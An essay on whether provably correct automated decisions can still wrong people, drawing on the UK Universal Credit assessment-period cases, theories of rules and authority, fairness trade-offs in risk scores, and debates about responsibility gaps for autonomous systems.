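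She found nothing in the documents to show that officials had pointed out the problem to the minister while they were designing the system. She held that the later failure to deal with it was irrational. By then the effect was well known, as the evictions in the housing example were after the newspaper reports.

Lord Justice Underhill, who agreed with her, added that a court should not call a rule irrational merely because it produces "hard, even very hard, results" in some cases. He thought this case was different because the harm was common, predictable and severe, and the people affected could not avoid it. An exception would not undermine the principle of monthly assessment, since the second wage was in the "wrong" month only because of how banks work.

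### The government's defences

The department argued that an assessment period was never meant to match anyone's pay cycle. This was hard to believe, because when it introduced the regulations in 2013, it had explained in its own documents that monthly assessment reflected the world of work, where about 75% of people were paid monthly. The department also told the court that the women's pay was irregular, but by that standard so is almost every monthly salary, since any payday can fall on a weekend or a bank holiday.

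A better argument was that a benefit for millions of people needs bright lines, meaning simple rules that apply regardless of individual circumstances. Any such rule produces hard cases. Someone a week short of 18 may need Universal Credit as much as someone who has just turned 18. Rose accepted this, and it was a large part of why she refused to read regulation 54 flexibly. But she thought it a much weaker reason to refuse one narrow exception, because the regulations already contained many. Compensation for victims of the Manchester bombing, for example, does not count as income. Some departures from counting what people actually receive favoured the government, such as a rule that treats people with savings above a certain level as receiving income from them even if they receive none.

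The department also feared that one exception would lead to demands for others. Rose did not think a carefully drafted exception would give people in quite different circumstances a legitimate claim to the same treatment. But the department had some reason to worry, because less than a month later a High Court judge extended her reasoning to people on four-weekly pay.

The department's main defence was the difficulty of changing its computer system, and Meers describes its case as a close approximation of "computer says no". The system had already cost £1.3 billion. One official told the court that a new calculator would cost at least many hundreds of millions of pounds, while another put the minimum at about £7.35 million, excluding savings lost through delay. Correcting an award by hand would take an hour and a half.

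Rose did not believe the change was impossible. Weekends and bank holidays are predictable, and even Easter can be calculated decades ahead. A program could detect that a person's payday was close to the end of their assessment period and move the second of two similar wages into the next period. The department had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". In 2012, officials had assured the minister that the system might be able to flag large changes in earnings for investigation.

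The lower estimate comes to about £86 for each of 85,000 claimants, which is less than Ms Johnson lost from a single missing allowance. This comparison is rough because the true cost may have been higher and the number of people smaller. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) put the number at less than 1% of working claimants. Judges are also not well placed to estimate software costs, and Rose was contradicting the people who ran the system.

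Later events mostly proved her right. The department introduced a manual correction within five months and automated part of the process the following year. After the judgment, the official in charge of Universal Credit, who had given evidence for the government, said that a solution was possible "without breaking some of the core concepts and core design", as Hall reports in *UC, wages and monthly assessment periods now*.

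### Why four-weekly pay came out differently

*Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021), a Court of Appeal case, concerned the same regulations and a much larger loss. Sharon Pantellerisco worked as a carer for her grandmother, who had dementia. A carers' centre employed her for 16 hours a week at the minimum hourly rate of £8.21 and paid her every four weeks.

Her problem was the benefit cap, which limited her household's benefits to £1,666.67 a month. The cap does not apply to people who earn enough, and the regulations set the threshold at the monthly equivalent of 16 hours a week on the minimum rate, or 16 × 8.21 × 52 ÷ 12 = £569.23. Four weeks' pay for the same hours was only 16 × 8.21 × 4 = £525.44. She received one payment in eleven of the year's twelve assessment periods, missing the threshold by about £44 each time, and two payments in the other.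 The cap cost her about £490 in each of the eleven periods, or £5,390 over the year, which was about eleven times the annual loss in Ms Johnson's example.

The High Court thought Ms Pantellerisco's case even stronger than Ms Johnson's, but the Court of Appeal overturned its decision. Underhill, who this time wrote the main judgment, called the similarity between the cases "superficial". Ms Johnson had a monthly salary, which the scheme was designed for, and the regulations were clearly meant to give her an allowance for every month. Moving her wage by a day or two was "fine-tuning". Ms Pantellerisco's pay cycle did not match the assessment period at all, which he called a "real and fundamental mismatch".

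The possible solutions also required deeper changes. Her barrister suggested counting hours instead of earnings, but the government had deliberately abandoned that approach when it designed Universal Credit. The department could instead treat wages she had earned but not yet been paid as if she had received them. An official warned that this would replace actual data with predictions and would be complicated for people with several jobs or fluctuating pay. Underhill thought the risk was real and that it was the minister's job to weigh it.

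He gave some weight to both Houses of Parliament having approved the regulations, though this was also true in Johnson. He also noted that some people could avoid the problem by working slightly longer or changing jobs. Ms Pantellerisco needed to work about an hour and twenty minutes more a week, but her grandmother's care plan fixed her hours. She later found an employer who paid her monthly.

The size of the harm mattered less than how much a solution would disrupt the scheme, because the test asks whether a reasonable minister could have struck the same balance. A minister may reasonably accept a large harm if the only ways to prevent it would damage the system. The result therefore depends heavily on which solutions the court considers, and Hall describes one that it did not. The department could have kept counting actual receipts and lowered the threshold to what a person earns in four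 weeks, £525.44, without having to predict anything. The drawback was that someone on monthly pay could have escaped the cap by working slightly under 15 hours a week. Underhill said that a court should intervene if there was a straightforward solution that it was irrational not to adopt, so this proposal might have made the case considerably closer. The Supreme Court refused permission to appeal in August 2022.

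### What the claimants could recover

In Johnson, the court declared that the method of calculating earnings was irrational and unlawful for people in the women's position, but left the government to work out the solution. *The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* took effect on 16 November 2020. If two regular monthly wages from the same job appear in one assessment period, the Secretary of State may now count one of them in a different period. In Ms Johnson's example, moving the wage of 29 March into the next period brings both awards back to £849.92.

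At first the department made these corrections by hand and relied largely on claimants to report the problem. The Social Security Advisory Committee worried that many people would continue to lose their allowance. It asked the department to publish, at least twice a year, how many people needed an adjustment and how many received one. The minister replied that the department did not have the data. Since August 2021 the system has been able to identify double wages automatically. In October 2022, however, Hall reported that it still missed some cases and that staff still seemed to make the adjustments by hand. The power to make these corrections does not extend to four-weekly pay.

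The new regulations also did not apply to assessment periods that had begun before they took effect. Hall had thought backdating unlikely in *UC and 'double payment' of wages* in August 2020, because the department would have to review all its unlawful past decisions. A hospital records assistant, paid on the last Wednesday of each month, appealed after receiving no Universal Credit for four assessment periods in 2020 because two wage payments were counted in each. A tribunal sympathised but dismissed her appeal because the amendments were not retrospective.

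In *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. The declaration bound the Secretary of State and applied at least from the decisions that Ms Johnson and the others had challenged in 2018. The department had therefore acted unlawfully in all four of its decisions about the records assistant, including two it made after losing in the Court of Appeal. Its computer had applied regulation 54 correctly each time, but the awards were wrong in law because the regulations themselves were unlawful for someone in her position.

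The Upper Tribunal could cancel the four decisions, but it could not calculate new awards, because the old formula was unlawful and the new one did not apply. It sent the case back to the Secretary of State and pointed out that staff had already overridden the computer by hand for Ms Johnson. CPAG's *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay*, a guide from the charity that represented the other three women, encourages advisers to challenge decisions about earlier periods and reports that tribunals have allowed such appeals. But the amending regulations provided no automatic repayment for people who had not challenged their awards. A successful appeal also corrects only the benefit, so Ms Johnson could recover her £120.96 but not her overdraft charges, and Ms Woods could not get back the promotion she had turned down.

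## Does a correct decision have to be an acceptable one?

Ms Johnson could at least ask a court to rule that the regulations were unlawful in her case. The evicted family in the housing example has no such hope, and an official could defend the decision to them with a short argument:

1. The decision follows from the rule and the facts.
2. A body entitled to make the rule made it.
3. Applying such a rule as written wrongs no one.
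4. Therefore, the decision wrongs no one.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion must be too. Many people accept a similar argument when they pay a parking fine they think is silly. A proof of correctness supports only part of the first premise, but in the housing case the dates are accurate and the specification matches the Act, so the family would have to dispute the second or third premise.

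### What the rule leaves out

In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that stands in for some purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it also stops some responsible fifteen-year-olds from driving, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless adults drive. For Schauer, the age limit is a rule rather than a rule of thumb because officials follow it even when it fails to serve its purpose.

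The 28-day rule was meant to stop payments for empty flats, and it treated the claimant's absence as a sign that the flat was empty. Three people were living in the family's flat, but the program could not account for this because it had no input for who else was at home. Goetze makes the same point about loans in the Blog of the APA. Students can sometimes get favourable offers without a credit history, and an applicant can tell a human adviser that she is a student. If an automated system does not ask, she has no way to tell it.

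Learned models also use stand-ins for what they are meant to predict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) mentions tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In practice, they predict whether the police will arrest that person again. This measure counts innocent people who are arrested as reoffenders and misses people who commit another crime without getting caught.

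The first premise is still true if "the facts" means the ones that the rule mentions, because the decision does follow from the rule and those facts. But the third premise is then a stronger claim, because it implies that the family has no complaint about the facts the rule ignores.

A better stand-in would help only some people. Schauer points out that a rule's purpose is just one of the reasons that bear on a decision. Suppose the authority ended support only when a flat was really empty. The family would keep their home, but a patient who lived alone would still lose hers after 40 days in hospital, and the rule would be doing exactly what parliament wanted.

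### Why being right does not confer authority

The second premise matters even if the decisions are good. Suppose that a university team trains a model that distributes housing support better than the Act does, by any sensible measure, and the authority quietly starts using it instead. In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher Estlund (2007) gives the objection to such a claim to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On this view, the model's better results would not by themselves give the team the right to decide how support is distributed.

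Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. Doctors know more about medicine than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from their patients' consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund doubts that expertise can provide it, because people who disagree about politics also disagree about who the experts are. On his view, a justification for political power has to be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Qualified views exclude those of the crazy and the vicious but include those of many people who are simply mistaken. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it would not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

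In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best", if true, is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that the test of general acceptability came close to assuming that democracy is right. He has a point, since Estlund leaves open exactly which points of view are disqualified, and the result of the test depends heavily on which ones are.

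But Estlund bases his case for democracy on its tendency to make good decisions, not on numbers. If fairness were all that mattered, he argues, a country could flip a coin between two proposals and save the cost of an election. People reject this because they expect voting after public discussion to produce better decisions than chance. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer has a duty not to release a convicted prisoner, even if the jury was mistaken, because a proper trial tends to reach the right verdict. In an earlier essay, *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, he rejects what he calls the correctness theory of legitimacy, which holds that a political decision is legitimate only if it is correct. Under that theory, nearly half the voters might deny that a new law was legitimate because they disagreed with it.

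*Authority and Expertise* also argues against rule by experts, but without relying on the test of acceptability. An expert's authority is meant to make up for people's unreliable judgement, so it is justified only if obeying the expert does not expose them to very similar problems. For example, people who cannot tell a good housing policy from a bad one may be no better at telling which model to trust.

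The second premise is true of the housing Act, because parliament was entitled to pass it. But parliament did not decide everything in the program. If an engineer decided whether a night at home interrupts an absence, the engineer made a small part of the rule, perhaps without authority. The premise was false in Ms Johnson's case. The Secretary of State was entitled to make regulations for Universal Credit, but not to keep irrational ones, however accurately the computer applied them.

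A rule can also have authority without being just. Estlund imagines a tax law that charges him too much, although a democratic legislature passed it after hearing his objections. He thinks he has to pay, but the law still overcharges him. He assumes that the tax leaves him enough for a decent life, and says that the duty to obey must have limits somewhere. A rule that makes a family lose their home is much closer to those limits. Even if the family has to accept the decision, it may wrong them.

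### Aristotle on exceptions

In *Part II* of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes stated an extreme version of the third premise when he wrote that nothing is unjust unless it breaks a law. If that is a definition, a lawful eviction cannot be unjust, but the family can make the same complaint in other words. They could use Hobbes's own term and call the eviction an iniquity. According to *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes*, he distinguished injustice from iniquity when speaking strictly, and he allowed that a sovereign could commit iniquity.

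Aristotle explained how a good law can produce an unjust result. *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, says that laws have to be general, but some matters are too varied for a general rule to be right every time. The lawmaker therefore states what is right in most cases, knowing that there will be exceptions. When one comes up, "the defect lies not in the law, nor in the lawgiver", but in the variety of human affairs. The law should then be corrected as the lawmaker would have corrected it if the case had occurred to him. Aristotle calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of each stone.

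Aristotle held that equity is a form of justice, and better than following the law as written where the two differ. So a sensible legislature can pass a sensible rule, an official can apply it correctly, and the result can still be unjust to the person concerned. If Aristotle is right, the third premise is false.

His test is what the lawmaker would have said, so the result depends on what parliament knew, even though the program would end the family's support on day 29 regardless. If nobody thought of hospital patients, or if long stays became common only with a new disease, parliament would probably have made an exception for them. But if the ministry had predicted that 300 patients a year would lose their support and parliament passed the rule anyway, it had already considered the case and decided against them. Equity would then have no omission to correct, and the family would have to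 argue that the rule itself is unjust.

Aristotle also describes the equitable person, who is willing to take less than his due even when the law is on his side. The Act did not require anyone to evict the family, so the landlord could have acted equitably by waiting for the rent until the new claim paid out.

### Why officials should follow rules anyway

If every official corrected the law whenever it seemed unjust, little law would be left. One advantage of rules is predictability. A tenant who knows about the 28-day limit can book a holiday of 27 days, whereas a limit of "a reasonable time" would leave her guessing. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller saw this as something like a bargain, in which the government tells people which rules to follow and they can count on officials to judge them by those rules. But he doubted that anyone could apply even a ban on vehicles in a park without asking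 what the ban was for. Predictability is also worth less to people who cannot act on it, such as a woman too ill to leave hospital.

Rules also help officials treat people equally. Goetze points out that a financial adviser with discretion might, consciously or not, be less likely to lend to people of colour. A fixed rule that does not mention race at least prevents the adviser from doing this case by case. A model trained on such an adviser's past decisions may reproduce the bias.

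Schauer thinks people often overstate the value of predictability, and relies mainly on two other arguments for following rules. One is that officials make mistakes when they try to do justice in each case. If following the rule produces six mistakes in a thousand and relying on judgement produces ten, it seems better to follow the rule. A single unjust result doesn't show that the rule produces more mistakes than judgement would.

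Counting the mistakes is not enough. Schauer says that their frequency has to be multiplied by the harm they do. Suppose that each of the six mistakes under the rule makes a family homeless, while each of the ten mistakes by caseworkers gives somebody an extra month's support, worth at most 900. The caseworkers' mistakes would then cost the public at most 9,000 in total, which is a small amount to spend to keep six families from becoming homeless.

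Schauer also argues that being right does not give officials the power to change a rule. Suppose Congress decided that the minimum age for senators should be 35 instead of the 30 set by the US Constitution. Even if it was right, it would not be entitled to apply the higher limit, because Congress cannot change the Constitution alone. Similarly, Schauer would not let a police officer tap a phone without a court order just because the officer had good reason to think it would do more good than harm. A caseworker who keeps paying the family's rent is changing the Act in much the same way. Perhaps she claims less power than a caseworker who cuts off a tenant after 20 days because the flat looks empty, since she only narrows the rule while the other caseworker extends it. Schauer finds that distinction plausible but warns that it depends on which misuse of power one fears more.

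He does not think officials should follow every rule whatever happens. He describes American law as giving rules presumptive force, meaning officials apply them unless there is a very strong reason not to. Officials take a quick "peek" for such reasons rather than searching for them in every case, and stop if something stands out. A clerk might stop after seeing "hospital" in the file. The housing program checks only the conditions in its specification, so replacing the clerk with the program makes the rule more rigid even though its text stays the same.

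These are good reasons for officials to follow rules, but they do not support the third premise. Schauer accepts that following rules faithfully will produce some "suboptimal, unjust, or downright silly results". A system that wrongs six people in a thousand may be justified if it is the best available, but those six people have still been wronged, and the state may owe them something.

The risk is not the same for everyone, since people with chronic illnesses are much more likely to spend 28 days in hospital. A defender of the premise therefore cannot reply that the unlucky ones have no complaint because everyone took the same small risk in exchange for a better system. The risk was also avoidable. A limit of 28 days, or 364 for patients, is as predictable as the original rule, treats like cases alike and gives officials no extra discretion, so these advantages of having rules are no reason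 to prefer the original.

### Putting ethics into the specification

If an exception for patients can be part of the rule, perhaps the authority could write all its ethical requirements into the specification and prove that the program meets them. Researchers have been trying this for some time, mostly with robots. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes how Louise Dennis and colleagues built agents that simulate the outcome of each available action and choose the most ethical one. A model checker, a program that searches the possible states of a system, can then verify the agents' behavior. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) also mentions work by Priya and Rao, who used a logic of obligation and time to check the fairness and explainability of loan-prediction systems.

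Drechsler and Plump's own design is simple enough to try on the housing case. The designers list ethical properties and give each a priority. For every possible action, the program counts the violated properties at each priority level. It compares two actions at the highest level where their counts differ and picks the one with fewer violations at that level. In one of their examples, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would endanger a life, a violation with priority 100, while lying would violate truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program therefore lies, although nobody has written an exception for lying to attackers.

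The housing authority could give "follow the Act" a priority of 100 and "do not make children homeless" a priority of 90. Ending the support on day 29 would make children homeless and continuing it would break the Act, so the program ends the support. If the authority swapped the two numbers, the program would continue the support. It would be provably correct in both cases. Drechsler and Plump say that such a proof is relative to the chosen priorities, and that formal methods cannot determine which ethics a society should choose.

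The design also lets the authority mark a property as a hard rule, which outranks all the others whenever some action complies with it. A public authority would probably have to make "follow the Act" a hard rule, because its officials are not allowed to let a program break the law. The program would then end the support whatever else was on the list.

Counting violations doesn't measure how serious they are. If the authority used the program to choose between a policy that makes one family homeless and one that makes 300 families homeless, each would violate the property once, and the two would tie at that priority level. The authority could add a property about the number of families affected, but it would have to anticipate the problem. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a fixed order of priorities may be too rigid, and suggest that future versions could use thresholds or measures of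 risk.

Someone also has to translate the situation into the program's terms. Drechsler and Plump discuss an assistant that pressures a user into a decision. If the system's description of the world classifies this pressure as ordinary persuasion, the assistant can be formally correct and still behave badly. In the housing case, whether ending the support will "make children homeless" depends on what the landlord does months later, so a program that checked only the next payment would detect no violation.

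The method would still be useful. It makes an authority's priorities visible, so that people can dispute them, and it reports a tie instead of hiding it behind an arbitrary choice. It also records which properties the chosen action violated, so when the program lies to the attacker, the lie is on record. An authority that used such a program on the family's claim would have a record that its correct decision violated one of its own ethical requirements, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a correct decision wrongs no one.

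### When fairness requirements conflict

Some requirements cannot all go into the specification because they contradict each other. Suppose that the authority uses a model to predict which absent tenants have abandoned their flats, and wants it to be fair to two groups of tenants. It measures three things in each group:

- Precision is the share of flagged tenants who really have left.
- Detection is the share of tenants who have left that the model flags.
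- The false positive rate is the share of tenants who have not left that the model flags anyway.

The groups differ in their base rate, the share of tenants who really have left. It is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. If precision and detection are both 80% in each group, the results for 1,000 tenants per group are as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have left | 500 | 200 |
| Have not left | 500 | 800 |
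| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| Detection | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A tenant in group A who has not left is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that shows why. Let p be the base rate and N the number of tenants in a group. The model correctly flags detection × p × N of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N tenants who have not left gives the false positive rate:

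false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × detection

With precision and detection at 0.8, the false positive rate becomes 0.2 × p ÷ (1 − p), which is 20% when p is 0.5 and 5% when p is 0.2. So if the authority proves that precision and detection are equal across the two groups, it also proves that the false positive rates are unequal. It could reduce the rate in group A to 5% and keep precision at 80%, but the model would then find only 100 of the 500 tenants who had left.

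COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, was the subject of a well-known dispute. Reporters at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high risk. The company replied that its high-risk label was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and showed that both sides could be right. In that data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the label were equally precise for both groups and caught the same share of reoffenders in each, this difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was larger, partly because the tool caught a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

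Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for three conditions on risk scores. A score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of reoffending in both groups. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the base rates are equal, and even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies to any method of assigning scores, so a panel of human experts would face the same conflict.

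The base rates may be misleading. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, the data will show a higher reoffending rate for that group even if both groups reoffend equally often. A proof that assumes the recorded rates are accurate would not reveal this.

People can reasonably disagree about which equality matters most. The authority may care about equal precision, because a flag is then equally strong evidence in both groups. A tenant who is still living in her flat has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is her chance of being wrongly flagged. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a choice, and Chouldechova writes that fairness "is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

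Chouldechova adds that the effect of an unequal error rate depends on how the score is used, since some risk scores are used to decide who gets extra help. If a flag only prompts the housing authority to phone the tenant, 100 people in group A and 40 in group B receive an unnecessary call. If the flag ends the tenant's support, the same people may lose their homes.

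## Whether correct decisions leave no one responsible

If the eviction wrongs the family but nobody is responsible, the case may be a responsibility gap. Philosophers have discussed such gaps since 2004, but their usual examples are machines that did something nobody had told them to do, so the idea may not fit a program that followed its instructions exactly.

### Machines that nobody controls

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with responsibility for harm caused by ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles don't normally explode and the user could not have allowed for it. Responsibility for a complicated machine is divided in much the same way by its operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts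 responsibility for the results as long as the machine works as specified.

Machines that learn while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its settings since leaving the factory. It learns by trial and error, so nobody can remove all its errors in advance. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody controls some of their actions well enough to be responsible for them.

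Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to war. An autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for a threat, but has its own reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow looks for someone to hold responsible:

- The programmers may have warned the military of the risk. The more the aircraft decides for itself, the less they can predict or control it, and Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home.
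- The commander would be responsible if the aircraft were merely unpredictable, like artillery that sometimes misses. But if it really chooses its own targets, the commander does not control the choice.
- The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow thinks that someone must be responsible for each death in a just war, partly because relatives are entitled to know who killed the victim and why. He therefore considers using autonomous weapons unethical. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend the use of these weapons and reply that the crucial moral question is not about responsibility.

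The housing program is unlike either machine. Matthias says people can inspect and correct a program made of explicit rules, and the authority accepts responsibility by running it as specified. Sparrow likewise holds that if a machine has little or no autonomy, any responsibility belongs to whoever put it in place. A proof of correctness strengthens both points because it lets the authority know what the program will do for every possible household.

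But Matthias also thinks that people are responsible only if they have alternatives to choose from. The housing authority knows what its program will do but has no lawful alternative, whereas the operator of a learning machine can switch it off but may not know what it will do next.

Some proofs also don't make a system more predictable. Matthias mentions that an engineer might be able to prove that the lift's average waiting time will eventually reach a minimum. That wouldn't let anyone predict how long the executive will wait on Tuesday. A cryptographic proof that an agency ran the model it had committed to has the same limitation. If the model is a large neural network, perhaps nobody can predict whom it will reject, and a provably correct decision could still fall into the responsibility gap Matthias described.

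### What counts as a gap

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, proposes a definition of one important kind of responsibility gap. It exists if and only if:

1. A "merely minimal agent" does something. This is an agent that can form beliefs, decide and act, but cannot be responsible for its actions.
2. No one is responsible for what it did.
3. If a human had done the same thing, that person would have been responsible.

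It is a stretch to say that three lines of code form beliefs, but Himmelreich includes computer programs among his examples. He adds this condition to exclude floods and landslides, and ending someone's housing support is much more like an official's decision than a flood.

The third condition causes more trouble. If a caseworker had ended the family's support by hand, most people would not blame her, because the Act would have left her no choice. There is then no gap, even if nobody else is to blame, because the program has not replaced anyone who would have been to blame. Oddly, this means that the more tightly the law binds officials, the harder it is for automation to create a gap. The result could be different if caseworkers used to have the power to make exceptions. A caseworker who refused to make one for a mother in hospital might well deserve blame, but the program that replaced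 her does not.

An official without discretion can also be responsible in other senses, since the family could still ask her to explain the decision. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, lists the four gaps that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish, which a verified housing program affects in different ways:

| Gap | What is missing | In the housing case |
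|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Depends on what parliament foresaw |
| Moral accountability | People who understand the system well enough to explain what they did with it | Mostly no gap, since the rule is short and the engineers can explain it |
| Public accountability | A public body that explains its decisions to citizens | The authority can explain the decision, but parliament has to justify the rule |
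| Active responsibility | People who see it as their job to prevent the harm | A gap, if nobody had to ask what the rule would do to patients |

Danaher also describes a European Commission report that adds a compensation gap, in which nobody has to pay for the harm. A proof of correctness helps people explain decisions, but it doesn't give anyone the job of preventing the harm or create a fund to pay for it.

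### What parliament foresaw, and what an official might have noticed

If parliament passed the rule despite the ministry's estimate that 300 patients a year would lose their support, parliament is responsible and there is no responsibility gap. It may have had a good justification, but then it owes the family that justification.

A sceptic could reply that parliament is not a person, and that most of its members never read the paper. Himmelreich mentions that groups might also be merely minimal agents. But if that is why nobody is responsible, the problem has little to do with software, because it would have been the same when clerks applied the rules by hand.

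If parliament could have foreseen the harm but did not, it is to blame unless it had a decent excuse for not looking, such as an emergency. There is again no responsibility gap in Himmelreich's sense in either case. With such an excuse, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the harm to the family, but a caseworker who applied the emergency law would not have deserved it either, so the third condition fails.

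The same seems true of the first evictions after the new disease appears. But the caseworker would have taken the family's call and known, weeks before the landlord acted, that they might lose their home. Although the Act required her to stop paying, it did not forbid her to phone the landlord or tell her manager that the rule was making patients' families homeless. If she did neither, people could reasonably blame her for keeping quiet.

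The program also ended the support without telling anyone. A human who did that might have been responsible, so if that is the action in question, there may be a responsibility gap after all.

How much the family loses by this depends on how often officials report such cases. Suppose each caseworker who handles one has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. After 20 cases, there is about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one has been reported. A program without a reporting function would have reported none. Its advantage over the caseworkers is that, if it records why people are away, an analyst could find all 20 families in an afternoon, though someone would have to think of looking.

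The authority may itself be responsible for not hearing about the evictions. Although it could not have foreseen the disease, it could have foreseen that any general rule will sometimes go wrong in unexpected ways. If it closed its phone line to save money, it is at least partly to blame when no one hears about the evictions. If it kept the line open and the family never called, a caseworker would not have known about them either, so there is no gap in responsibility. A gap remains only in the fairly narrow case where the authority made a reasonable effort to find another way to detect the problems its caseworkers used to notice, but still missed one that a caseworker would have caught.

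### Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice

Philosophers call this way of closing a gap "tracing". Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) give the usual example of a drunk driver, who may have had no control over the car when it crashed but is still responsible because he earlier chose to drink. With automated systems, the earlier choice is usually the decision to deploy the system.

Himmelreich makes a related argument about commanders. He imagines a killer with a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer controls whether one of them dies, though not which one, and is obviously responsible. In the same way, a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon controls whether some target might be bombed, even if the weapon selects the target. Good intentions do not remove this responsibility. If the head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky rescue and both the climber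 and a ranger die, the head has to answer for taking the risk, even if it was the right decision.

Himmelreich also gives a test for control. A person controls an outcome if they could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and would not occur if they did not. In the housing case, the outcome might be that some patients lose their support. Caseworkers would have ended the same payments on the same days if the authority had never deployed the program, so the outcome does not depend on the decision to deploy. Himmelreich limits his argument to cases where deploying the system carries a risk and not deploying it does not.

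The authority may still have had control in some other sense, since he offers the test only as a sufficient condition for control. But parliament clearly meets the test, because without the Act no patient would have lost support under the 28-day rule. Tracing the eviction only to the decision to deploy the system therefore stops too soon, since parliament's decision to pass the rule made the difference.

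This may still not be enough to blame parliament. Himmelreich thinks it is trivially foreseeable that mistakes might happen with a weapon. But a rule-maker has to foresee a more specific type of harm, and in the version with the new disease, parliament had no reason to expect that patients would lose their support. Parliament may also have done nothing wrong when it passed the Act, unlike the drunk driver, who had done something wrong before getting into the car.

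Tracing responsibility back to the decision to deploy a system is more useful when that decision changes what happens to people. An agency that replaces its caseworkers' discretion with a fixed rule, or a fixed rule with a learned model, cannot say that the caseworkers would have reached the same results.

### Doubts about whether there is a gap

Daniel Tigard, whose argument Danaher summarises, thinks that much of the debate is confused. If we can trace the harm to a human, that human is responsible and there is no responsibility gap. If we cannot, and we cannot sensibly blame the machine either, there is still no gap, because nobody is a suitable target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one.

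This argument is fairly convincing about blame. If parliament and the authority both took proper care, the family would be wrong to insist that somebody must be guilty. But the argument is less convincing about answerability. When the family asks why support ends for people in hospital, they are asking the government to justify its law, which is reasonable whether or not anyone did anything wrong.

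Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp also doubt that there are responsibility gaps. As Mainz and colleagues report, they argue that in the relevant cases either someone is indirectly responsible or the harm is blameless. This fits the housing case quite well, since Parliament is indirectly responsible if it foresaw the evictions, and the harm may be blameless if it could not have foreseen them. But even if the harm is blameless, it remains an open question whether the government should pay for it.

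Mainz and colleagues list Peter Königs among those who question whether responsibility gaps are possible, but Champagne (2025) reports that he grants that they occur in some cases. He seems to doubt that they are a problem. For the evicted family, having nowhere to live is certainly a bigger problem than a responsibility gap. But an active responsibility gap matters even to someone who does not care about blame, because if nobody is responsible for noticing what a rule does, more families are likely to lose their homes.

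By 2023, according to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias thought that closing the responsibility gap meant tackling powerful companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. A legislature is different because it can change the rules, so it is harder to excuse once it knows their effects.

### Too many responsible people

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, the difficulty is that too many people are responsible. By "responsible" he means answerable. In his view, a person is answerable if they caused or contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

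Kiener's main example, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to walk away and say that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can only tell them that he did his best and it was not enough. If a self-driving lorry hits someone, the engineers, testers, regulators, safety consultants and users could all be in the driver's position. Kiener admits that it would be impractical to make all of them answer and unjust to pick out a few.

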